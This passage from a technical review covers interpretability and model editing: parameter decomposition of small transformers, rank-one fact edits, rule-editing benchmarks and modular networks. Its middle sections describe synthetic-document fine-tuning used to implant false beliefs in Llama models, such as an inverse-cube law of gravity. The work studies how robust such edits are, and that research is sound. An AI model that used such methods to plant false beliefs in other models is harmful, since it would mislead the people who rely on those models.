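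Another network computed 100 functions of the form y = x + max(0, x) with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method still found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed a function's output as long as that function's component remained, although some components also helped compute a second function. This supports Saha and colleagues' finding that functions can be separable even when individual neurons are not specialised.

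*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) made the method more practical. It used rank-one pieces within single matrices, which take far less memory, and replaced the gradient estimates and the preset number of components with the learned importance g and random values of r. The recovered columns were now within about 3% of the right length. The new version also worked on a network whose functions were spread over three layers, which the first version had struggled with. But a mechanism that spans several matrices now comes out as several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

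The first version split the output matrix of the 100-function network into roughly one component per function. With the stochastic version, its developers found that the network uses the whole matrix as a single block, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of the preset number. So even in these tiny networks, the researchers did not know all the true mechanisms in advance. Each function had only one input, so these tests did not include a rule that relates two variables, such as quantity × unit price.

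A third test comes closer to a rule that works for any value. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) studied a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and output whichever token followed it. The first layer adds information to that token's position showing that it follows the marker. The second layer uses this information to attend from the final marker to the token and copy it. The decomposition used one query piece and one key piece in each layer to direct attention, and 11 further pieces in the second layer to carry the token's identity, which could be any of 128. The part that finds the token is therefore largely separate from the part that carries its value.

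Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. After they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still named Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The links seem to be separable, but each covers one fact in one direction and is not a general rule for finding an athlete's sport.

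### Decomposing a whole language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a version called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. Random values of r rarely produce the most damaging combination of partial removals, so an optimiser now also searches for harmful values during training. A new penalty discourages pieces that serve two unrelated purposes, because it is larger for one piece needed half the time than for two pieces each needed a quarter of the time.

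Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of text. About 10,000 pieces had a role, and the average token needed 205 of them. With only the pieces needed for each token switched on, the network's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original network had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the selected pieces leave out much of what it learned.

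Many of VPD's pieces respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as opening angle brackets or words like "and" and "or". To measure this, the researchers gave a language model several examples that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored very small importance values, the language model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with the features of ordinary transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues built their replacement model from a type of transcoder.

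VPD reproduced the network's predictions better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts. This comparison favours VPD because it is trained on the network's final output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce one layer at a time. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD under their training conditions but badly under others. Some transcoders trained with the original network's activations as input raised the loss by as little as 0.18. When each layer instead received the errors of earlier substitutes, transcoders trained this way raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

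VPD was also less likely than transcoders to split one operation into many narrow pieces. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost all of their extra features, often by splitting existing ones. VPD is therefore a better tool for testing whether a network has a separate entry for 6 + 9, although the network studied is far smaller than Claude.

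However, its pieces were less consistent from run to run than those of two kinds of ordinary transcoder. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the directions that the pieces write to had an average best-match similarity of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoders scored 0.81 and 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, finding a piece in one run is weak evidence that the network has exactly that part.

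### One computation in several attention heads

Researchers often treat each attention head as a unit, as Yang and colleagues did when they patched heads one at a time, but VPD's pieces can extend across all the heads in a layer. Like many language models, the model decomposed with VPD has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. One query piece and one key piece produce this behaviour, and the same two pieces also direct other heads in the layer to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

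This pair is a good example of a reusable part because it works on almost any token. But the network needs the query piece on about 97% of tokens, so removing it would probably disturb many abilities.

Other pieces are much narrower. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", but they also link verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. They match a pattern of words and don't reliably identify the verb's subject.

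### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main influences on this prediction along two routes. On one, pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries a female signal to the position of "lost". Removing the final piece of this route makes "his" the most likely next word. On the other, pieces in the third layer respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

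For "The prince lost", the female route is missing. The pieces in its place respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, which suggests that the network predicts "his" unless something signals a woman. This looks more like a default with an exception than a single rule that takes the noun's gender as a variable and chooses the matching pronoun. The attention step is general because it fetches information from the previous token, whatever it is. It helps here because "princess" comes directly before "lost".

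Six pieces on these routes were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full network. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose the worst strengths for the pieces outside the set. In a similar test, a set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but many others affect whether the network gives it, partly by suppressing alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues think that, for the same reason, much of the earlier work on subnetworks has underestimated the number of parts involved.

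A bracket example gives clearer evidence of separate functions. After "< u , v", the network predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces lowers this to 0.046 and shifts probability to other delimiters, such as ")". The network still predicts a closing delimiter, but it has largely lost the information about which one to use.

### How robust is the decomposition?

If VPD had perfectly identified the unneeded pieces, no choice of strengths for them would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the optimiser more steps to find harmful strengths. They measured the divergence between the original and masked networks' predictions, which is 0 if they are identical:

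| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the network therefore does much worse than guessing, even though the optimiser changed only pieces that were supposed not to matter.

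Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Circuits that an input doesn't use can still add small amounts of positive and negative noise, which normally cancel out. An optimiser could remove only the negative noise, leaving the rest to add up to a large error. To limit this, the test has to use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so that it finds general flaws rather than accidents of one input.

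Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition needs to be robust only to the changes people are likely to make. This is reasonable for removing a single piece, but less reassuring for combining explanations of separate examples into an account of the whole network, because that requires many combinations of pieces to work together. They say it remains unclear how much robustness this would take.

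### Are the pieces rules?

A rank-one piece can implement a very simple rule. With a fixed rate of 10%, tax = 0.1 × price needs only one piece, which takes the price and outputs a tenth of it. If the rate can vary, no single matrix can calculate rate × price, because doubling both the rate and the price quadruples the tax, while doubling all the inputs to a matrix only doubles its output. The network has to do the multiplication by combining several pieces, in attention or in the nonlinear step of an MLP.

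VPD reveals the least about these meeting points. The routes in the princess example show how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not the formula that combines them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained the network's full computation. Most of the pieces they describe are pattern detectors with a fixed response, and a rule relating several variables would need a group of them. The pieces that direct attention to the previous token come closest to a general rule.

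A better test would be to decompose a network with a known rule for two variables, such as the small transformer in which Exoo and colleagues found a single adder. If the method works, it should find one group of pieces that handles every sum, not a separate group for each pair of numbers. Two papers may also make larger models easier to test. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that recovers only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of data, such as arithmetic problems, and so needs much less computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes scaling up the method by tying the pieces more closely to activations.

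### Rewriting one piece by hand

Because each piece reads one direction and writes another, researchers can change a piece's response while keeping the condition that triggers it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. In the third layer, they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one piece with a direction that strongly favours the letter "o", so that the network would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

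The researchers compared the result with LoRA adapters, small trained additions to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" in the same places while leaving predictions for the 20 tokens on either side unchanged. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

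The hand edit needed no examples of its own, but it depended on a decomposition that had taken 400,000 training steps. The researchers had also used the chosen piece to find the adapters' training examples. They describe the test as "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the network seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. The edit left the other five emoticon pieces unchanged, so it added a strong new response but didn't replace everything the network had learned about completing emoticons.

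## Editing experiments: can one rule be changed and the change carried through?

Editing experiments directly test whether a rule can be revised independently. An edit fails if it corrects one answer without changing the answers that follow from it, or if it changes unrelated answers.

Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit changed the model's response to one narrow pattern, so it had few consequences to check. Most research on editing uses larger language models and changes single facts, though a few recent studies have tried to change rules.

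### How a direct edit works

The best-known methods for editing weights directly are ROME (rank-one model editing) and MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer), both from 2022. They locate the layers that matter for a fact, then change the weights there. Both methods treat a weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. After the model reads a subject such as "France", W receives a list of numbers k, called the key, and returns another list, called the value, which later layers use to produce "Paris".

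To make the model name Rome as the capital of France, an editor finds a value v* that leads to "Rome" and changes the matrix so that it returns v* for the same key. The simplest way to do this is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*. For any other key q, the output changes by v* − Wk multiplied by kᵀq / (kᵀk). If q is orthogonal to k, this factor is 0 and the output stays the same. If the factor is 0.3, the output for q changes by 30% of v* − Wk. ROME refines the formula to limit the change for keys that are common in ordinary text, and MEMIT makes many edits at once across several layers.

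These methods suit facts that a model stores as separate entries. A rule also has to work for inputs that nobody has listed. Replacing one entry changes the rule only if every use of the rule depends on that entry. Any consequences that the model stores in other entries keep their old values.

### The consequences of a changed fact

Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. If an edit changes a model's answer for the capital of France to Rome, for example, its answer for the river that flows through the French capital should change to the Tiber.

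In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used a program to find regularities in a database of facts and a language model to turn these into questions about such consequences. After editing GPT-2 models with ROME and two other methods, they found a gap of up to 24% between scores on the edited facts and scores on related facts.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret. In one example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. One of the regularities is that spouses share a citizenship, so her husband should become Australian too. But married people often have different citizenships, so a model that kept him British would not be wrong. Another regularity, about thumbnail images, led to the question "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?" but has no bearing on the answer.

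Many of the original edits also seem to have failed, and a model that has not learned a new fact cannot be expected to infer its consequences. On one dataset, GPT-2 Medium edited with ROME scored only 16.4 out of 100 on the edited facts and 8.7 on the related facts, measured by word overlap with the expected answer.

Niu, Peng and colleagues report the same kind of failure in *RelEdit*, where models struggled to reason about related concepts after an edit to one concept's definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *UniEdit* that most editing datasets overlook the variety of ripple effects. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) use logical rules to work out the related facts so that an editor can change those too. This may make a model's answers more consistent, but the editing program, rather than a reusable rule inside the model, is then working out the related facts.

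In all these experiments, a fact changes but the rules connecting it to other facts stay the same, as when a tax rate changes.

### Two hundred altered rules

Zhang and colleagues' RuleEdit benchmark (2026) tests changes to rules. It contains 80 rules related to geometry, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, expanded it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One of their edits changes the geometric mean of two numbers:

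| Form | True rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | √(ab) | √(a + b) |
| Description | The square root of the product | The square root of the sum |
| Instance, for 16 and 9 | 12 | 5 |

A model that had fully adopted the altered rule would also give 10 instead of 48 for 36 and 64, although nobody had edited that pair. It would also have to give up some familiar uses of the geometric mean, such as averaging growth factors. If an investment grows fourfold in one year and ninefold in the next, the average growth factor is 6, the true geometric mean of 4 and 9, because 4 × 9 = 6 × 6. The altered formula gives about 3.6, and growing by that factor twice multiplies the investment by only 13 instead of 36.

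Wang and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of the rule's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured

recovery = probability of the answer after restoring the layer − probability with the noise

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, recovery was greatest in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for instances. The peaks came in the same order in three other models, although in Llama 3 8B they were closer together, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. For each form, the researchers used 200 prompts, each copied five times to make 1,000. The copies may help average out random noise, but they don't provide evidence about more rules.

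Their editing method, distributed multi-layer editing, makes one change in the early layers for the formula and description together, and a separate change in the middle layers for the instance. For each change, it looks for the matrix that minimises

the sum of ‖Wk − v‖² over all the keys and their new values

The table gives average scores out of 100 for four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Generalisation covers reworded questions, and instance portability measures whether the model applies the new rule to numbers. Rule understanding measures whether the model's formula, description and instances agree with the new rule, and locality measures whether unrelated knowledge stays the same.

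| Method | Generalisation | Instance portability | Rule understanding | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 39.4 | 31.2 | 14.9 | 35.6 |
| MEMIT | 45.8 | 31.5 | 15.9 | 40.6 |
| New rule in the prompt | 61.5 | 43.2 | 25.8 | Not measured |
| Distributed multi-layer editing | 55.1 | 57.1 | 76.0 | 46.1 |

The new method's main claimed improvements over stating the new rule in the prompt are 13.91 points in instance portability and 50.19 points in rule understanding. Stating the rule in the prompt did better than ROME and MEMIT. Results varied by model, and in Llama 3 8B the new method scored only 41.2 for instance portability and 45.9 for rule understanding.

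Locality measures whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. The new method's average locality score was 46.1, which was better than ROME's and MEMIT's but too low for its edits to count as independent revisions.

### One changed rule or three sets of answers?

If a model uses a single stored rule for the geometric mean, changing that rule should change every calculation that depends on it. Wang and colleagues instead used a separate edit to give the model a new numerical answer. In their printed example, both the edited question and its reworded version ask about 16 and 9. The model could therefore pass both by storing the answer 5 for that pair, without changing how it calculates geometric means. Only pairs not included in the edit can show whether the rule has changed.

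A comparison of several versions of the method shows where the improvement came from. The scores are for Qwen2-7B:

| What the researchers edited | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|
| One form at a time, with MEMIT | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| All three forms, in one default block of layers | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| All three forms, in the traced layers | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| The same, with a shared edit for formula and description | 64.6 | 87.6 |

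The MEMIT baseline seems to have scored poorly on rule understanding mainly because each edit contained only one of the three forms, while the test covered all of them. When the researchers wrote all three forms into the default layers, the score rose by almost 63 points. Using the traced layers added only another 2.4 points.

This fits an earlier result about facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not show which layer was best to edit. They could also change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing had located it.

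The traced layers helped more with instances, adding about 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 5 in Llama 3 8B. The model may store instances in those layers, or editing the instance in a different block of layers may keep that edit from interfering with the edits to the formula and description. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the traced layers with other pairs of blocks.

The different peaks also don't prove that a model stores a rule twice, because a single stored rule might produce peaks in different layers. A model only has to recall a formula to state it, but to answer a numerical question it also has to do a calculation. Researchers could test this by editing only the formula and description, then asking about new pairs of numbers. If the answers changed correctly, the calculation would depend on the edited rule. All the versions with traced layers also included an edit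 to the instance, so they cannot test this.

### An inverse-cube law of gravity

Changing the geometric mean mostly means attaching a familiar name to a different formula. A law of physics has consequences throughout the world it describes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B act as if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of its square:

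F = G × m1 × m2 / r³

The orbit models discussed earlier had to infer a law of gravity from positions, but Llama's training text probably contained Newton's law many times.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning. They first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which Newton discovered an inverse-cube law. A language model then produced textbooks, news articles and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

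A model edited to follow an inverse-cube law of gravity should also change its predictions about the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii from the centre of the Earth. Under Newton's law, gravity there is 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the Earth's surface. Under an inverse-cube law with the same surface gravity, it would be 60³, or 216,000, times weaker. An orbit at the same distance would then take about 7.7 times as long, or roughly 210 days. The edit should leave other laws unchanged, including the inverse-square law for the force between electric charges.

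The formula alone does not determine every consequence. Slocum and colleagues note that an inverse-cube law might change the length of the year, or some other mechanism might preserve it. Their description of the imagined world helps settle such questions. Researchers running an editing experiment have to decide what else would be different before they can mark the model's answers.

The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text containing the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law.

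The revision was incomplete, because the model could still identify the new law as wrong and the law it used depended on the question. The request to find an error may have made the model more likely to reject the new law. However, the same request usually failed to make fine-tuned models reject more plausible falsehoods, such as an invented result for a 2022 referendum in Kansas, so the request probably does not explain the whole effect.

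### Prompts, direct edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of introducing 24 false claims. They put the claim about gravity in the least plausible group, with claims that the Berlin Wall was a hoax and that some bees fly faster than sound. They report most results by group and give no separate scores for gravity, so the comparison shows how the methods handled such claims in general.

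For the first method, the researchers chose the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. Models given this prompt often used a false claim in related tasks, though less reliably when the claim was in the least plausible group. They tended to abandon the claim when told to question what they had been taught. This suggests that the prompt changed what the models said without replacing what they had learned in training.

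The direct edits used AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to avoid changing how the model handles a large sample of other text. It did poorly in every kind of test, often implanting one part of a claim without producing a consistent account of the rest.

Synthetic documents worked best overall. Models trained on them used most of the false claims in new tasks and defended them when questioned, but the method worked less well for the least plausible claims. In one test, the researchers showed each model the full true account and the full false one and asked which was more likely. Neither prompted nor fine-tuned models chose the false account very often for the least plausible claims.

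### What else the training changes

Fine-tuning on documents can also affect unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues found that models sometimes brought up the implanted claim when it was barely relevant. For example, a model trained to say that a drug had done well in trials mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and putting a special marker before each synthetic document reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

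Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact had become worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics had hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

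The researchers also tried a method that doesn't require separate training for each new fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact placed there as something it already knew.

For new false facts, the researchers counted how often the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. This model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. But when a user insisted a false fact was wrong, it gave up the fact more readily than separately trained models did.

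The researchers changed the model's weights to teach it a general way of using facts from a particular part of the prompt. Each new fact was still an input. This method avoids some of the damage caused by training on a single fact, but it does not show that anyone can replace an existing rule in the weights.

### Why an edit might fail

An edit can fail for at least three reasons:

- **The rule is scattered.** Several parts of the network hold versions of it, and the edit does not reach them all.
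- **The rule is tied to other knowledge.** The edit changes the rule, but the network can recover the old one from other things it has learned.
- **The editing method is weak.** The network has a rule that someone could revise, but the method makes too narrow a change or changes the wrong weights.

The RuleEdit results fit the first explanation, because writing the edit in all three forms worked much better than writing it in one. They also fit the third, because a method that stored narrow answers would need a separate edit for each kind of question even if the network had only one rule.

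There is better evidence that the content of a claim matters. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability Llama assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most measures, these probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims in how well fine-tuning worked. An inverse-cube law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft, and this knowledge may help it recover the original law.

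But a well-known law probably also appears in more kinds of training text, so a network may hold more separate versions of it. The correlation therefore does not show whether the rule is stored in separate versions or tied to other knowledge. Conflicting knowledge also does not always restore the original answer. When researchers pointed out contradictions, fine-tuned models' answers often still supported the implanted claim, with vague attempts to reconcile it with the conflicting knowledge.

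The strongest evidence for the third explanation is that synthetic documents worked on many claims where AlphaEdit failed in the same model, so the model's answers on those claims could be changed. AlphaEdit replaces the object in a short statement, which is awkward for a claim with several connected parts. If a statement left out the context, the model could not connect it with the other statements, and if it included too much, the edit became attached to the surrounding words instead of the intended subject. Adding more edits with different wording for each claim did not consistently help.

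The variety of the training documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Extra variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but greatly improved its ability to use the claim in other tasks. Similarly, *Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of medical knowledge, reports that edits based on explanations written by the model generalised better than edits containing only simple answers, which generalised poorly.

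A simple change to the weights can be enough. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with rank-one LoRA adapters, which worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. ROME also makes a rank-one change, so rank alone cannot explain why direct edits do worse. LoRA adapters usually modify many matrices and are trained to predict whole documents, while ROME works from a single key and value.

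Even so, training on 40,000 varied documents could produce much the same result by changing many separate answers, so success does not prove that the model has one revisable rule. The estimates about distant planets are stronger evidence for a single rule if the documents did not discuss such planets. A better test would leave a whole category of consequences, such as tides, out of the documents and then ask the model about it.

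Researchers could also test each editing method on a network whose rule they had already located, such as Exoo and colleagues' small adding transformer. If a method failed to change that network's addition rule, the method itself would probably be the cause, because the rule isn't scattered across the network or tied to much other knowledge.

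## Networks built from separate modules

Some researchers divide a network into separate modules before training, instead of looking for rules in an ordinary network. Several small networks hold the possible rules, and a routing step selects which of them act on each input. The designer sets the boundaries between modules, but training determines what each one contains.

### Modules that compete for the input

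*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that most processes in the world affect each other only occasionally. For example, two balls on a table move independently until they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects every unit to every other unit. To keep k unrelated processes apart, it would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of those connections to exactly zero, which is 90% for ten processes. Goyal and colleagues removed such connections in advance by splitting the network's memory into groups of cells and giving each group its own weights.

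At every time step, the network goes through four stages:

1. Each group compares its current state with the input, using attention, and also with a blank input made of zeros.
2. The groups that give the blank the least attention become active. The designer sets how many, for example four out of six.
3. The active groups read the input and update their states. The others keep their states unchanged.
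4. The active groups read information from all the groups through a second attention step.

This design generalised well by the standards of 2019. One task was to repeat a short sequence after a delay of 50 steps in training and 200 in the test. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while a transformer's rose to 0.54 and an LSTM's to at least 3.56. In a simulation of bouncing balls, modular networks trained with four balls predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did.

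Another task was to recognise handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels. All the networks trained on images 14 pixels wide. When tested on images 19 pixels wide, the modular network was right 73.4% of the time with four of its six groups active, compared with 52.2% for an LSTM of the same size. With five groups active, it was right only 43.1% of the time, so the benefit depended heavily on the number of active groups.

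Better generalisation does not show that each group held one rule. The design also makes reuse difficult, because a group contains both a state and the weights that update it. If two groups track two balls, each has to learn the same laws of motion separately. Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues (2023) criticise the design for conflating objects with mechanisms in *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms*.

### Rules that apply to any object

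In *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) represented rules separately from objects. They borrowed the idea from production systems, an older approach to artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as rules with a condition and an action. In their version, each object has a slot, a list of numbers that describes its current state. Each rule has a small MLP that carries out the action and a vector that helps determine when to use it. Any rule can act on any slot, so the same collision rule can apply to every ball.

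The network updates an object in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into slots.
2. The network compares the slot it is going to update, the primary slot, with each rule's vector and selects the best match. Random noise in the scores lets it try other rules during training.
3. It compares the primary slot with all the slots and selects one as context.
4. The selected rule takes both slots as input, and the network adds the rule's output to the primary slot.

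Suppose two balls of equal mass collide head-on. Ball A has a velocity of 2 and ball B, coming the other way, has a velocity of −1. If the collision loses no energy, the balls exchange velocities, so a correct collision rule would calculate

change in velocity = contextual velocity − primary velocity

Suppose A is the primary slot. The collision rule gets a matching score of 2.4 and a rule for rolling freely gets 0.9, so the network selects the collision rule. It selects B as the context because B's slot scores 1.8 and A's own slot scores 0.3. The rule outputs −1 − 2 = −3, which changes A's velocity from 2 to −1. When B is the primary slot, the same rule outputs 2 − (−1) = 3, which changes B's velocity from −1 to 2.

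The example leaves out two difficulties. The network selects the rule using only the primary slot, so A's slot must already contain some sign that another ball is touching A. The order of updates also matters. Didolkar and colleagues built a parallel version, which updates all the slots at once from their old values, and a sequential version, which updates one at a time. If the sequential version updates A first, B's update uses A's new velocity. The rule then gives −1 − (−1) = 0, so B's velocity does not change. A trained network would need to keep A's old velocity somewhere in A's slot or learn a different rule.

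Even so, the sequential version did better on bouncing balls. Didolkar and colleagues say this is because collisions are rare, so most slots need no rule at a given moment. The parallel version did better on stacks of blocks, which are constantly in contact.

In simple tests, networks learned a separate rule for each operation. A network with four rules learned to shift digits up or down and rotate them left or right. It used a different rule for each operation in all 20,000 cases, although the input named the operation. In a second test, the network had to add or subtract coordinates, and the input did not name the operation. The step that selected a rule had access to the correct answer, but the rule itself did not. Each of the four rules again handled one operation.

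The network separated the operations less cleanly when it had a fifth, spare rule. About 70% of additions to the horizontal coordinate used one rule, but 19% used the rule that handled almost all horizontal subtractions. Revising that rule to change subtraction would therefore have changed some additions too.

Separate rules do not explain all of the gains on physical predictions. In a simulation of blocks pushing each other, Didolkar and colleagues' network predicted the future better than a graph neural network, which updates every object using every other object. But they gave their network only one rule to make the comparison fair, so its advantage must have come from updating one object at a time with one other object as context.

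### Functions and shared context

Nguyen and colleagues addressed the difficulty of selecting a collision rule without information about the other ball. Their network first compresses information about all the objects into a short summary. It then uses the summary to select a small network for each object and includes the summary in that network's input.

They tested it on PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which the player places a ball so that two other objects end up touching. On unfamiliar types of puzzle, it scored 57.4 on a measure that rewards solutions found in few attempts, compared with 42.6 for a neural production system. On familiar types, the scores were closer, at 82.9 and 80.5.

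Nguyen and colleagues tracked when each of the five small networks was active and identified one for collisions, one for sideways movement, one for falling and one for standing still. The fifth had no clear function. One test also suggested reuse. After training on data in which blue objects were always fixed floors, the network still predicted the movement of a blue ball, although it distorted the ball's shape. When the researchers assigned the small networks at random in another environment, a ball moved in the wrong direction. This shows that the choice of small network affects the predicted movement, but not that removing the falling rule would leave collisions intact.

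In *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) borrowed from programming the idea that a function accepts only certain types of input. Each function in their network consists of two vectors, a signature that determines which inputs it accepts and a code that determines what it does with them. All the functions share one larger network, the interpreter, which carries out the code, so adding a function means adding only two vectors.

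To test whether the functions were reusable, Gondal and colleagues trained a network on 20 formulas made from approximate versions of "and", "or" and "not", then adapted it to ten new ones:

| What they retrained | R² on the new formulas |
|---|---|
| Only the vectors that represent the new tasks | 0.920 |
| Those vectors and the routing | 0.986 |
| The whole network | 0.995 |

Changing only the routing worked almost as well as retraining everything, which suggests that the network could combine existing functions in new ways. But the first row shows that the network could achieve much of this performance without any change to the routing.

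In an image classifier of the same design, removing functions at random lowered accuracy gradually. Gondal and colleagues take this as evidence that the functions can work on their own. This is weak evidence that the functions are separable rules, because accuracy could also decline gradually if they did much the same thing.

The design had limited success with new combinations of rules. On puzzles that ask which of eight pictures completes a grid, it scored 77.0% on familiar kinds of puzzle, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary vision transformer. When the test combined rules, properties and objects in ways absent from training, it scored 20.0% and the transformer scored 15.9%, while guessing would give 12.5%.

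### A test with known rules

A modular network might do well because it is easier to train, even if its modules don't correspond to rules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, examined this with data whose rules they had written themselves. In the simplest task, the input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the number c of the rule to apply:

y = α_c × x1 + β_c × x2

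Each rule has its own α and β. For example, rule 1 might be 2x1 + x2 and rule 2 might be x1 − x2, so the inputs 3 and 1 give 7 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. Other tasks suited networks based on attention or recurrence. Mittal and colleagues varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds:

- A **monolithic** network handles all the rules together.
- A **modular** network has as many modules as there are rules. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the network averages the answers using weights based on those scores.
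- A **modular network with restricted routing** calculates the weights from c alone, so that x1 and x2 cannot affect them.
- An **ideally routed** network sends each rule's examples to that rule's own module.

With enough capacity, the monolithic network can represent any function that the modular networks can, so any advantage of the modular networks comes from the solutions that training finds.

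Mittal and colleagues measured two ways in which routing can fail. Collapse means that the network leaves some modules unused or nearly so. For R rules and R modules, one measure is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least used module)

A second measure of collapse takes all the underused modules into account. Specialisation means that each module handles its own rule. One measure of its absence uses mutual information, which is how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active:

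lack of specialisation = 1 − (mutual information between rules and modules) / log R

For both formulas, 0 is the best result and 1 the worst. With four equally common rules and four modules, they give:

| How the network routes examples | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every rule uses all the modules equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules have their own modules, two share one, and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
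| One module handles every rule | 1 | 1 |

Ideal routing performed best in most comparisons and sped up training. Its advantage was large when there were many rules, but with only a few, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better.

Learned routing fell well short of this. Modular networks generally outperformed monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. Making the routing depend only on c helped but did not close the gap. The learned routes were more specialised than random ones but used the modules less evenly. Both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew.

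This failure occurred even though every input included a label for the rule to apply, which ordinary text and images rarely include. The result agrees with the theory of deep linear modules, in which gradient descent found the systematic rule only when each module was already connected to the right inputs and outputs.

The experiment is limited because the individual rules were mostly simple linear formulas and the networks had unlimited training data. Mittal and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for each design, and better settings might narrow the gap. They tested generalisation only mildly, on longer sequences or inputs with a wider spread, so the results do not show how well ideal routing would handle a new combination of rules.

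### Why one module takes over

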